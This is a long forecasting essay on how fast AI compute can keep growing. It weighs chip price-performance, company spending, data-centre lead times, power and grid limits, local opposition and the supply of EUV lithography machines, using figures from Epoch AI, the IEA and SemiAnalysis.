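Chip efficiency here means speed per square millimetre of silicon, and chip output is the total area that factories produce worldwide. For 2025 to 2028, he expected efficiency to grow 1.35 times a year, output 1.65 times and the share used in one training run 1.5 times, while training time stayed constant. Multiplied together, these give growth of 3.3 times a year, though he rounds to 3.4.

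Two of these factors can't keep growing so fast. By romeo's estimate, AI chips took only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production in 2025 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. AI chip production could therefore grow by taking over existing capacity, but eventually it would need new factories. The share of chips used in a single training run also has to level off. After that, he expects efficiency to grow 1.2 times a year and output 1.3 times, for combined growth of 1.56 times a year.

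If compute grows 1.56 times a year, another 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years and arrives in 2045. By 2050, that rate would give more than ten times as much compute as growth of 1.4 times a year.

The two forecasts hold different things constant. If factories produce 30% more silicon every year and total spending is flat, the price per square millimetre has to fall by 23% a year. romeo suggested that chip-makers' profit margins explain part of the gap, because they should shrink when demand grows more slowly. He acknowledged that this would happen only once and couldn't explain the whole gap.

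Avoiding chip sellers' profit margins could lower the cost of computing power by as much as a few years of hardware progress would. According to Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, whereas buyers of the GB300 also pay Nvidia's margin. But chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. Nesov calculated that an H100 system cost about $49,000 per chip in total, including $33,800 for the server. Even if 90% of the server's price were profit, removing that profit would cut the total by 62%. At 1.4 times a year, improvements in performance per dollar would achieve the same cut in less than three years.

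That case was deliberately extreme. Nesov later cited SemiAnalysis figures for a newer data centre, in which Nvidia's chips account for $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion that a gigawatt costs. If those chips cost a quarter as much, the gigawatt would still cost $33.5 billion, so a dollar would buy only 1.5 times as much computing power. If competition from Google and Amazon reduces Nvidia's margins before 2028, the extra growth will come before the slowdown, leaving less for afterwards.

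Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, raised the opposite concern that growth could fall well below 1.4 times a year. He argued that chips have improved because the industry has spent exponentially more on research, and that sales of AI chips will fund most of that research in future. If spending on AI chips stops growing, research budgets will stop growing too, and he thought hardware gains might then drop to almost nothing.

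Nesov replied that chip advances take many years to reach the market, so research funded by the boom of 2022 to 2030 could keep improving chips well into the 2030s. He agreed that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stalled. Todd conceded that mobile phones and other products might pay for enough research. Expecting almost no gains seems too pessimistic, because a flat research budget still pays for research every year. But Todd's argument is a good reason to expect the rate of improvement to decline gradually during a long plateau in spending, perhaps towards the 1.2 or 1.3 in the table. romeo expects price-performance to improve by about 1.4 times a year until 2045 if nobody builds artificial general intelligence by then. His forecast includes a fourfold gain from lower Nvidia margins, but the SemiAnalysis figures imply that this is too much for a whole data centre.

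Nesov later moved the date to 2045, for a different reason. He had assumed that the largest AI company would never spend more than in 2028. But the largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19 to $26 billion in 2025 money, and by early 2025 the largest cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If spending grew by a similar factor again, the largest AI companies of 2050 could spend $420 billion a year, or $840 billion on a system that takes two years' budget. That is six times the $140 billion of 2028, an increase that would otherwise take about five years of growth at 1.4 times a year.

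Spending would grow about 1.1 times a year and price-performance 1.4 times, so computing power would grow about 1.54 times a year. Nesov and romeo agreed that this was roughly plausible for 2028 to 2045. Nesov doesn't expect smooth growth, though. He thinks a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 would bankrupt many AI and cloud companies, and that spending would then recover from a lower level.

The comparison with the dot-com boom is a weak basis for dating the slowdown, because it relies on one earlier boom and on the spending levels of early 2025. SpaceX alone plans to spend at a rate of $140 to $160 billion a year by the end of 2026, or five to eight times the largest dot-com projects. The comparison does support the more modest claim that flat spending for 20 years would be unusual in a growing economy. For a world without transformative AI, growth of 1.5 times a year therefore seems a better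 central estimate than 1.4, if research keeps improving chips.

### Why compute keeps growing after spending levels off

The growth factor of 1.4 applies to the newest training system. A company's total compute would grow faster than that for several years, because even with flat spending the company would keep adding new chips to its old ones. Epoch AI makes the same point about the world's total compute.

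Suppose a company buys its own chips and its compute has been growing 3.55 times a year. Its spending then levels off, and it retires no chips for five years. The table shows how much its total compute would grow each year.

| Years since spending levelled off | If price-performance improves 1.4 times a year | If price-performance stops improving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
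| 2 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

In the middle column, the company's compute grows 12-fold in five years, while the amount it buys each year grows only 5.4-fold. In Todd's worst case, chips stop improving, but the company still ends up with 4.6 times as much compute.

The table fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well because they rent compute, and with flat spending they can rent more only as rents fall. However, suppliers invest much more in a new system than they charge for it in yearly rent, as an example from Nesov shows.

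In the example, a 5 GW training system costs $200 billion to build, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling. If construction takes two years, suppliers invest $100 billion a year. The AI company pays $45 billion a year to use the finished system, about a third of the hardware's cost. When newer chips arrive two years later, the company moves to them, and the supplier rents the old ones to someone else.

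At that price, the supplier needs almost four and a half years of rent to recover $200 billion, not counting the cost of electricity, staff and interest. The low rent therefore depends on other customers wanting older chips. If demand for those chips collapsed, suppliers would have to charge the first tenant more or build less.

Reusing buildings would also lower costs. Once power and cooling requirements stop changing so much between generations, suppliers can install new chips at old sites and spend $70 billion a year instead of $100 billion. Nesov estimates that these effects together would let the same funding support about twice as much compute a few years after the slowdown. He considers this a small correction to his date, because improving price-performance alone doubles compute in about two years. The correction matters more for forecasts that end in 2035, since the extra compute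 would soften the start of the slowdown.

### Nesov's 2026 figures for one company

Nesov's original trend required a 5 GW training system in 2028. During 2025 he lowered his estimate to 2 GW because he saw little sign that anyone was planning 5 GW sites. In 2026 he raised his estimates again, and he now expects a leading AI company to have 3 to 4 GW of first-party compute at the end of 2026 and 40 GW at the end of 2030.

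The additions and growth rates below start from the middle of his range for 2026. The last column uses his assumptions that a gigawatt runs roughly 1 million H100e of Blackwell chips, 2.6 million of Rubin chips or 3.2 million of Feynman chips, the generation Nvidia plans after Rubin. It assumes that the capacity added is half Blackwell and half Rubin in 2027, all Rubin in 2028, and all Feynman in 2029 and 2030.

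| End of | Compute stock | Added during the year | Growth in GW | Growth in H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 3–4 GW | about 2 GW | about 2.3 times | not calculated |
| 2027 | 10 GW | 6.5 GW | 2.9 times | 4.2 times |
| 2028 | 17 GW | 7 GW | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 2029 | 28 GW | 11 GW | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 2030 | 40 GW | 12 GW | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

On these figures, the slowdown begins in 2028, when growth in computing power falls by about half. The yearly additions keep rising until 2030, so the figures don't yet show the flat spending in the 2025 argument. But the additions rise by only 9% in the last year, which suggests a plateau would begin around 2030. The last two growth rates are the least certain because the conversion for Feynman is Nesov's guess about a chip nobody has built yet.

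He revised his numbers partly because Nvidia's design for Rubin is much faster at 8-bit arithmetic than he had expected. He estimated that training hardware from 2027 to 2029 would do two to four times as much work per gigawatt as he had assumed, so even a 2 GW system would keep training compute on its earlier trend. He also saw stronger evidence that AI companies would have 10 GW each by the end of 2027. The model trained for release in 2029 could then use 5 GW, about a third of the company's 17 GW. This returns his forecast for a 5 GW training system to late 2028, the date in the original post.

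Higher expected revenue was another reason. In the 2025 discussion, Nesov used the largest technology companies to estimate that a moderately useful AI product could earn on the order of $100 billion a year. By early 2026, better reasoning models and coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code had persuaded him that AI companies could plausibly earn $1 trillion a year before 2030 to 2032. That much revenue would raise the spending limit that the 2025 argument depended on.

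He also changed his method. When romeo proposed starting from the world's chip supply, Nesov answered that a company's share of that supply wasn't a meaningful guide to its spending unless the share became extreme. But he based his new figures for 2028 to 2030 on a SemiAnalysis estimate of world AI compute. If Dylan Patel's forecasts are right, a company on Nesov's path would have about a tenth of world capacity at the end of each year from 2027 to 2029.

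That nearly constant share is Nesov's main disagreement with the view that the leading labs will take most of the world's chips. Two companies on his path would have 34 GW at the end of 2028, compared with the 80 to 90 GW implied by the shares Patel gives. Nesov's figure is closer to the public contracts, which support about 16 GW for OpenAI by then and 9.5 GW for Anthropic. His 10 GW for 2027 looks high for Anthropic, whose known contracts suggest about 6.7 GW.

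By 2030, however, Nesov's 40 GW is almost twice what OpenAI's named sites would provide. A company on his path would average 34 GW during 2030. At the $9 billion a year per gigawatt in his rental example, it would pay about $306 billion, almost exactly the 2030 bill implied by OpenAI's $750 billion spending projection. That assumes rents fall to $9 billion. At the $13 billion per gigawatt OpenAI paid in 2025, the same capacity would cost about $440 billion.

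The cost of adding this much compute is harder to reconcile with Nesov's earlier view. At $50 billion per gigawatt, suppliers would invest about $600 billion to add 12 GW for one company in 2030. In his 2025 post, Nesov treated a $770 billion training system in 2030 as out of reach without a commercial transformation. The new figure covers all of the company's compute, including inference that earns money, so lenders might be more willing to finance it. The investment would still depend on much of the commercial success that the original forecast excluded.

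Even on this more generous path, Nesov expects growth to slow. He expects each leading company's compute to grow two to four times every year until 2029, then more slowly until 2035 and more slowly still after that, unless artificial general intelligence arrives first. He also expects slowing growth in the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) in the largest models that companies can serve to customers. He estimates about 2 trillion in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before.

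More revenue wouldn't necessarily prevent this slowdown. Nesov estimates that revenue of $1 trillion a year could pay for a training system of 30 to 50 GW. He doesn't expect one company to have such a system until around the mid-2030s, because suppliers would need several more years to expand production and build it.

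## The view that building takes longer as projects grow

Growth in compute could slow even if companies have enough money, because larger projects take longer to finish. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that longer lead times, the waits between planning a project and using it, would soon slow companies down. The trend at the time would have given OpenAI a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected lead times to delay this until around 2035.

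### Why lead times would slow growth

A thousand times more compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to fund growth in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking how well the resulting AI products sell before paying for the next. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip-makers reacted with disbelief.

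Each step also takes longer than the one before, because larger orders need things that nobody has in stock. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days. Hundreds of thousands of chips often need a new data centre, and tens of millions may need a new chip factory. Edelman and Ho estimated the wait at each scale:

| What limits the project | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
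| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Across the table, the lead time rises by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment. The last increase in lead time is the least certain. Going from $30 billion to $300 billion adds about two years, all because of the new chip factory. But TSMC builds factories for all its customers, so an AI company doesn't normally order one and wait for it. If TSMC expands early enough, the AI company waits only for buildings and power.

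Edelman and Ho applied the argument to a company's total compute. They thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share of their chips.

### How the delay accumulates

Edelman and Ho estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that this was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in 5.3 years, in late 2030. This is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year for each tenfold step would delay the date only to 2032.

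The delay is longer if each expansion has to wait for the results of the last one. The table below divides the growth into 2.2-fold steps, each of which used to take a year. Each step adds about four months to the lead time, so each takes about four months longer than the one before.

| Compute reached | Date on the old trend | Time this step takes | Date with longer lead times | Growth per year during the step |
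| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | 1.0 years | Mid-2026 | 2.2 times |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | 1.3 years | Late 2027 | 1.8 times |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | 1.7 years | Mid-2029 | 1.6 times |
| $351 billion | Mid-2029 | 2.0 years | Mid-2031 | 1.5 times |
| $773 billion | Mid-2030 | 2.4 years | Late 2033 | 1.4 times |
| $1 trillion | Late 2030 | 0.9 years (part of a step) | Late 2034 | 1.3 times |

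This is close to Edelman and Ho's date of around 2035. More than half of the delay occurs only if companies wait for one project's results before starting the next. If projects overlap, a longer lead time delays each project only once.

The other important assumption is how quickly lead times rise. Edelman and Ho's best guess is "around a year" per tenfold increase, but in their closing caveats they treat eight months as the main estimate and four months as plausible. The next table shows when OpenAI would reach $1 trillion under each assumption.

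| Added lead time per tenfold increase | If each step waits for the last | If projects overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 2034.8 | 2032.7 |
| 8 months | 2033.5 | 2032.0 |
| 4 months | 2032.2 | 2031.4 |

So far, companies have overlapped their projects. OpenAI leased the 10 GW Ohio campus for 20 years before using any of it, and Anthropic's commitments run to 2045. At the end of 2025, the five largest hyperscalers had signed $662 billion in leases that had not yet started, according to a count by the rating agency Moody's cited in Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America*. Investors protect themselves mostly through contract terms such as optional capacity and SpaceX's 90-day cancellation clause. These terms let a customer stop if AI products sell badly, but don't delay the project otherwise.

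Rising lead times would still slow growth even if projects overlap. A company that triples its power capacity every year grows tenfold in 2.1 years. If rising lead times add a year to each tenfold increase, each one takes 3.1 years, and capacity grows by a factor of 2.1 a year instead of 3. That is a large reduction, but growth then stays at that rate instead of slowing further with each tenfold increase.

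OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed yet. Its compute bill roughly tripled in 2026, faster than the 2.2 times a year that Edelman and Ho used in their example. This is weak evidence against them because, by their reasoning, the delay would be only about four months by late 2027. The end of 2027 will be a better test. If OpenAI has 12 GW then, its power capacity will have grown about elevenfold since mid-2025. At Edelman and Ho's growth rate, with longer lead times, even a tenfold increase would take until 2029.

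### How fast companies have built since 2025

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date the construction of large AI sites in the United States. It records when crews begin clearing land, when the first building starts running and when the whole site passes 1 GW. If it has no direct evidence that a building is running, it usually assumes the building starts 150 days after workers finish the roof, so its dates could be off by months.

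Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW during 2026, with Colossus 2 the fastest at about 12 months. By November, probably only two or three had reached it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 1,037 MW of IT power for Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which houses Project Rainier, 946 MW for Colossus 2 and 824 MW for OpenAI's Abilene site. Including cooling and electrical losses, the first two are above 1 GW. Abilene is also above 1 GW if its site power is more than 1.2 times its IT power, which is quite possible. Its developer, Crusoe, had aimed for 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after starting construction, so the project is at most slightly late.

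SpaceX has built much faster than the lead times in Edelman and Ho's table, but its larger site still seems to have taken longer. According to Heffernan, it finished Colossus 1 in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92. If those were all H100s, the site would have drawn about 290 MW after seven months. Colossus 2 was due to take about 12 months to reach a gigawatt. That is five more months for a site 3.4 times as large, or about nine extra months per tenfold increase in size, which is close to Edelman and Ho's estimate. Two sites can't establish a trend, and the 12 months was a projection.

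The number of chips running at Colossus 2 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast 1.4 million H100e for 2026. Musk's September list of chips implies almost exactly that number, but Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* gives Epoch AI's current estimate as 1.1 million. Depending on which figure is right, SpaceX either met the forecast or fell about a fifth short.

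Edelman and Ho were probably too pessimistic in citing late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion site to exceed 1.5 GW. However, Meta's compute for 2026 shouldn't include the 1,632 MW of IT power that Heffernan, reading Epoch AI's database through another tool, reported as already live there in October 2026. That figure is almost certainly wrong. It would make Hyperion by far the largest AI data centre in the world, but New Carlisle is first in Epoch AI's own November ranking, with 1,037 MW. A 921 MW campus in Virginia is third in Cleanview's separate ranking of operating American sites, behind New Carlisle and Colossus 2. The 1,632 MW may be capacity that Meta plans to have later.

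Hyperion still looks likely to open earlier than Edelman and Ho thought. Epoch AI projects that it will have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, which would draw about 1.4 GW if all the chips were Rubins and 3.1 GW if they were all Blackwells. Meta announced the site in late 2024 (ServerNews, *5 ГВт за $50 млрд*, 2026), so it would reach that size in about three years, rather than the four to five that Edelman and Ho gave. Three years is still at the upper end of their general range for very large data centres.

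The best evidence for their argument is the expected size of the largest site. The leading data centres had about 100,000 H100e in mid-2024, and Colossus 2 had 1.1 million two years later. This fits the doubling time of seven months in Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch AI expects the next record-breaking sites to arrive more slowly:

| Site | Projected date | Computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
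| Colossus 2 | July 2026 | 1.1 million H100e |
| Goodnight, for Google DeepMind | October 2027 | 2.0 million H100e |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | November 2027 | 3.5 million H100e |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 3.7 million H100e |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | Late 2028 | 5.1 million H100e |

The last figure is from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026). On these projections, the largest site grows 4.6-fold in a little over two years, doubling about every 13 months. Epoch AI describes the sites due around the start of 2028 as a return to the earlier trend, but doubling every seven months would give about 6.5 million H100e in January 2028.

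SpaceX could prove these projections wrong. If it installs all three batches Musk announced for late 2026 at or beside Colossus 2, the campus will have about 3 million H100e, almost a year before Epoch AI expects any site to reach that size.

A company can increase its total compute without making its largest site bigger, because it can build many sites at once. The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses satellite images to track 93 large AI data centres worldwide. Their potential capacity grew tenfold in two years and reached 17 GW in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The sites should have about 50 GW when complete. If a 1 GW site takes two years to build, ten built at the same time can also take two years, as long as there are enough turbines, transformers, grid connections and workers for all ten.

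### How much capacity the IEA expects by 2030

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* suggests that there won't be enough data centre capacity for the fastest plans. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that the world has about 120 GW of data centres of all kinds and that the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030. Three-quarters of that would be for AI, or about 90 GW in four years. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects 120 GW in 2027 and 2028 alone.

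The IEA's 90 GW of new capacity is enough for OpenAI's and Anthropic's known contracts, which would add about 26 GW between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. If two companies each followed Nesov's path to 40 GW, they would need 73 GW, leaving little for Google, Meta, SpaceX and every company in China. Patel's figures imply that the two labs would have 80 to 90 GW by the end of 2028, which would require almost all of the IEA's new capacity two years early.

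The IEA has barely changed its forecast for 2030 since 2025, even though investment has risen sharply. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA) says that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and would probably spend 75% more in 2026. *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) explains that bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment and technology cancel out much of the extra demand. That is plausible, but a forecast that assumes lasting shortages could easily be too low if buyers pay enough to end them. SemiAnalysis bases some of its forecast on signed deals, which could be delayed. The total will probably fall between the two forecasts.

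### Grid connections

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest part of a project. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean wrote in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) that connecting a large new source of electricity to the American grid takes more than five years, while a gigawatt data centre takes about two. More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting for connections, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* (2026). The IEA estimates that grid investment would have to rise by about 50% by 2030, from roughly $400 billion a year, to keep up with demand.

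The shortage is concentrated where developers most want to build. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grid can currently supply even at its peak. The IEA doesn't expect developers to build all of them. Many will be speculative applications, so the queue overstates real demand.

Data centres can connect sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is busiest. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study which found that the American grid could take another 76 GW if data centres reduced their demand for about 22 hours a year. A company would lose very little computing time by doing this. OpenAI has an agreement of this kind with Georgia Power. But 76 GW would last only from 2026 to 2028 in a fast buildout. The spare capacity is also spread across the country, so a 10 GW campus needs new power plants, though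 a 100 MW data centre can use the spare capacity in one area.

### Gas turbines and on-site power

Many developers therefore plan to generate their own electricity from gas. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that in August 2026 the IEA counted about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to American data centres, almost as much gas capacity as the European Union has. In 2025, the three largest turbine makers expected to sell about 100 GW of turbines over five years to all their customers. At that rate, they would need nine years to supply the American data-centre plants alone.

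Few of these projects have got far. *The IEA Weighs in*, an account of the IEA's spring report, gives a five-year lead time for gas turbines and says developers had proposed 70 GW of on-site generation but were building only 5.6 GW. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the slow progress to technical and financial difficulties, including sudden swings in how much power AI chips draw.

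Dwarkesh Patel and Dean argued that AI companies could pay turbine makers to expand. Turbines cost about $1 billion per gigawatt, and power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's total cost. Paying double for 100 GW would give the three manufacturers an extra $100 billion, as much as they would invest in 20 years at 2025 rates. The argument is even stronger because a gigawatt of compute rented for roughly $1 billion a month at 2025 prices, so getting the power a month earlier could be worth as much as the turbines.

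So far, the manufacturers have expanded cautiously. They nearly went bankrupt after expanding for a short-lived electricity boom in the early 2000s, and a new factory needs decades of orders to pay for itself. The IEA expects the manufacturers to increase output modestly at existing factories. An AI company could remove most of this risk by paying for the factory or guaranteeing its orders, but the factory would still take time to build.

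Smaller generators are faster to get. SpaceX used them to expand its Southaven plant quickly, and other developers are installing jet engines. Tom's Hardware reports that jet engines are becoming scarce too, especially their turbine blades. Solar panels are plentiful, but Dwarkesh Patel and Dean calculate that a 1 GW data centre would need 4 to 7 GW of them, plus batteries. Panels that follow the sun would take about 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers. Fixed panels might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers, which would make solar a more realistic way to build quickly.

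Nuclear power is unlikely to help much before 2030. By spring 2026, data-centre companies had signed conditional agreements for 45 GW of small reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but the reactors still have to be built.

### Transformers, buildings and workers

Transformers, which convert electricity to a voltage a site can use, take two to three years to arrive. Companies used to avoid part of this wait by moving into old factories that already had large power connections. QTS, a data-centre developer, built the 921 MW Virginia campus around a closed memory-chip plant, and SpaceX put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory. Few old industrial sites can supply a gigawatt, so this shortcut works less well as projects grow. Developers can order standard transformers before choosing a site, but that ties up money and helps only if manufacturers have spare capacity.

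Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company had AI chips it couldn't use because it lacked finished buildings to put them in, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI pożera Amerykę. Gigantyczne centra danych potrzebują już własnych elektrowni*. The article also cites figures from the property firm CBRE, according to which capacity in the eight largest American data-centre markets grew by a third in the year to mid-2026, but only 1.4% of it was vacant, and companies were already reserving space in buildings due in 2028.

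Dwarkesh Patel and Dean suggest making complete sections of data centres in factories, with the racks, cooling and power equipment already connected. Workers would then spend less of the usual 18 months assembling parts on site. Building many sites at once would also be easier, but the designs would have to stay the same for several generations of chips.

Prefabrication would also reduce the need for skilled workers, who may become the scarcest input. The 1.2 GW Abilene site employed more than 5,000 people, or about 4,200 per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis expects 70 GW to be built worldwide in 2028. If each site takes two years, building at that rate would keep 140 GW under construction and need nearly 600,000 workers at Abilene's staffing level. The United States has about 8 million construction workers but only 800,000 electricians.

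Higher pay can attract electricians from other building work, and Dwarkesh Patel and Dean think this will be enough for the next few years. Attracting workers to remote places is harder. Hyperion alone, in a rural part of Louisiana, will employ more than 7,500 people at its peak, who will need to build power plants as well as data centres. Edelman and Ho did not include the time to train workers in their estimates, so a lasting shortage would make the slowdown worse than they predicted.

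### Local opposition and pauses

Companies can also fail to get permission for a project even when they have the money and equipment for it. In March 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup they opposed building an AI data centre in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). A Pew survey that summer found that 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

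In November, voters approved restrictions or rejected pro-construction proposals in 40 of the 41 local ballots. Opponents presumably put measures on the ballot where they were strongest, so the result is better evidence of opinion in those places than in the whole country. But it gives officials elsewhere a good reason not to approve unpopular projects.

Opponents can also delay projects in court. Lawsuits and local resistance have held up the start of Stratos, a planned 9 GW campus in Utah that would use more electricity than the rest of the state. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, the Tonawanda Seneca tribe and the Sierra Club are fighting a 500 MW New York project in court, and the state hasn't decided whether the governor's July executive order on the largest data centres applies to it.

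The number of blocked projects still seems small compared with the buildout. AIAIAI.FYI's hand-checked and surely incomplete list has eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects, while Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI sites that are operating or under construction. Developers can move to places with less opposition. The fifth-largest site on Kiplinger's list is in Johor, Malaysia. But moving takes time, because developers have to find land, power and permits again. Opposition is most damaging to multi-gigawatt campuses, which few places could host even without opposition.

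Electricity bills are one of the main complaints. *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* reports that OpenAI has promised to pay the full cost of its power and the infrastructure it needs, publish its sites' electricity and water use, and commission independent noise studies. The company also wants governments to make similar commitments compulsory for the whole industry.

These promises address the risk that a utility upgrades the grid for one large customer and spreads the cost among everyone, which can raise bills. The IEA has so far found no clear relationship between data-centre growth and electricity prices. OpenAI's promises are voluntary, and paying for power doesn't reduce land use or pollution from gas turbines. But the promises may make it easier to get permits, and the extra cost is small compared with the price of the chips.

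Proposals to pace AI development would affect computing power differently depending on whether they limited training or construction. When OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, it could still use its chips to serve customers, and its suppliers could keep building. A training pause of a year or more would probably reduce orders for new data centres, but companies would still owe rent on capacity they had contracted for.

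A pause in construction would have nearly the opposite effect. Companies could keep training with the chips they had, and if the pause covered only new projects, sites already under construction would keep adding capacity for about two years. Growth would slow most after that, and the slowdown could last well beyond the pause because new sites take years to finish.

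## The view that chip factories set the limit

A chip factory takes two to three years to build, and the machines inside it come from suppliers that expand even more slowly. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Dylan Patel argued that these machines would become the main limit on compute by 2028 or 2029. Based on his figures and the machine-maker's current plans, the world could add at most about 180 GW of AI chips in 2030, and more likely around 120 GW. That is plenty for the contracts OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but too little for both companies to keep tripling their power capacity.

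### How a chip reaches a server

AI chips start as patterns printed on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Factories print the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machine reflects light off a mask carrying one layer's pattern and onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, goes through about 70 printing steps, 20 of them with EUV.

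TSMC cuts the finished wafers into dies, then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Making the newest DRAM also requires EUV.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to expand | How much AI uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | ASML | One to two years per order; new ASML plant from 2029 | About 40% of machine time in 2026, as calculated below |
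| Advanced wafers | TSMC | 2–3 years for a new factory | Nvidia alone, about 70% of 3-nanometre output in 2027 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Faster than a wafer factory; capacity grew about 2.5-fold in 2024 | Most of it |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 2 years for a new factory | Nearly all HBM, but less than half of all memory |

Memory is now the stage of chip production with the tightest supply. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Then AI models began to reason at length, which takes far more memory per user, and the price of DRAM roughly tripled. Patel estimates that memory accounts for 30% of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026. He expects little new factory space for memory until late 2027 or 2028.

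Ordinary DRAM is a poor substitute for HBM because it is too slow. One HBM stack takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of a chip's edge and transfers about 2.5 terabytes per second. Ordinary DRAM along the same edge transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, so most of the chip would be idle for lack of data. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so each gigabyte made for an AI chip uses wafer area that could have produced three or four gigabytes for phones.

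### Why the limit would pass to lithography

Patel bases his argument on how long each shortage takes to fix. Packaging limited the supply of AI chips a few years ago, followed by power and data centres, but suppliers could expand fairly quickly. He expects the main shortage in 2026 and 2027 to be clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chip-making machines stand. Once new clean rooms open, chip-makers will need enough EUV machines to fill them.

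ASML can't quickly make more of these machines. Inside each one, a laser hits each droplet of molten tin three times to produce the light, and about 18 nearly perfect mirrors direct it onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at up to nine times the acceleration of gravity while staying aligned to within about a nanometre. ASML builds the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and spends months reassembling it. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people work on the mirrors at Zeiss, the German company that makes them.

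ASML's latest statements suggest the shortage may come slightly earlier than Patel expected. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the company's planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand (*Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans*, The Korea Times, 2026). The shortfall looks moderate so far. An analyst quoted in LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) expected TSMC to get 38 EUV machines in 2027, when it wanted about 45. TSMC would then get about 16% fewer new machines than it wanted that year, but it would still have all its older ones.

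### From machines to gigawatts

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM. Each time an EUV machine prints one layer across a whole wafer counts as one pass:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

The DRAM and 5-nanometre wafers bring the total to about 2 million. He assumes that a machine prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

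75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this to 3.5. He expected about 700 machines to be in use worldwide by the end of 2030, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

ASML now plans to build more EUV machines than Patel assumed. He had thought that even a very aggressive expansion would reach only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and would add 30% in 2027, and that it was studying another 30% increase for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) calculates that this would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025.

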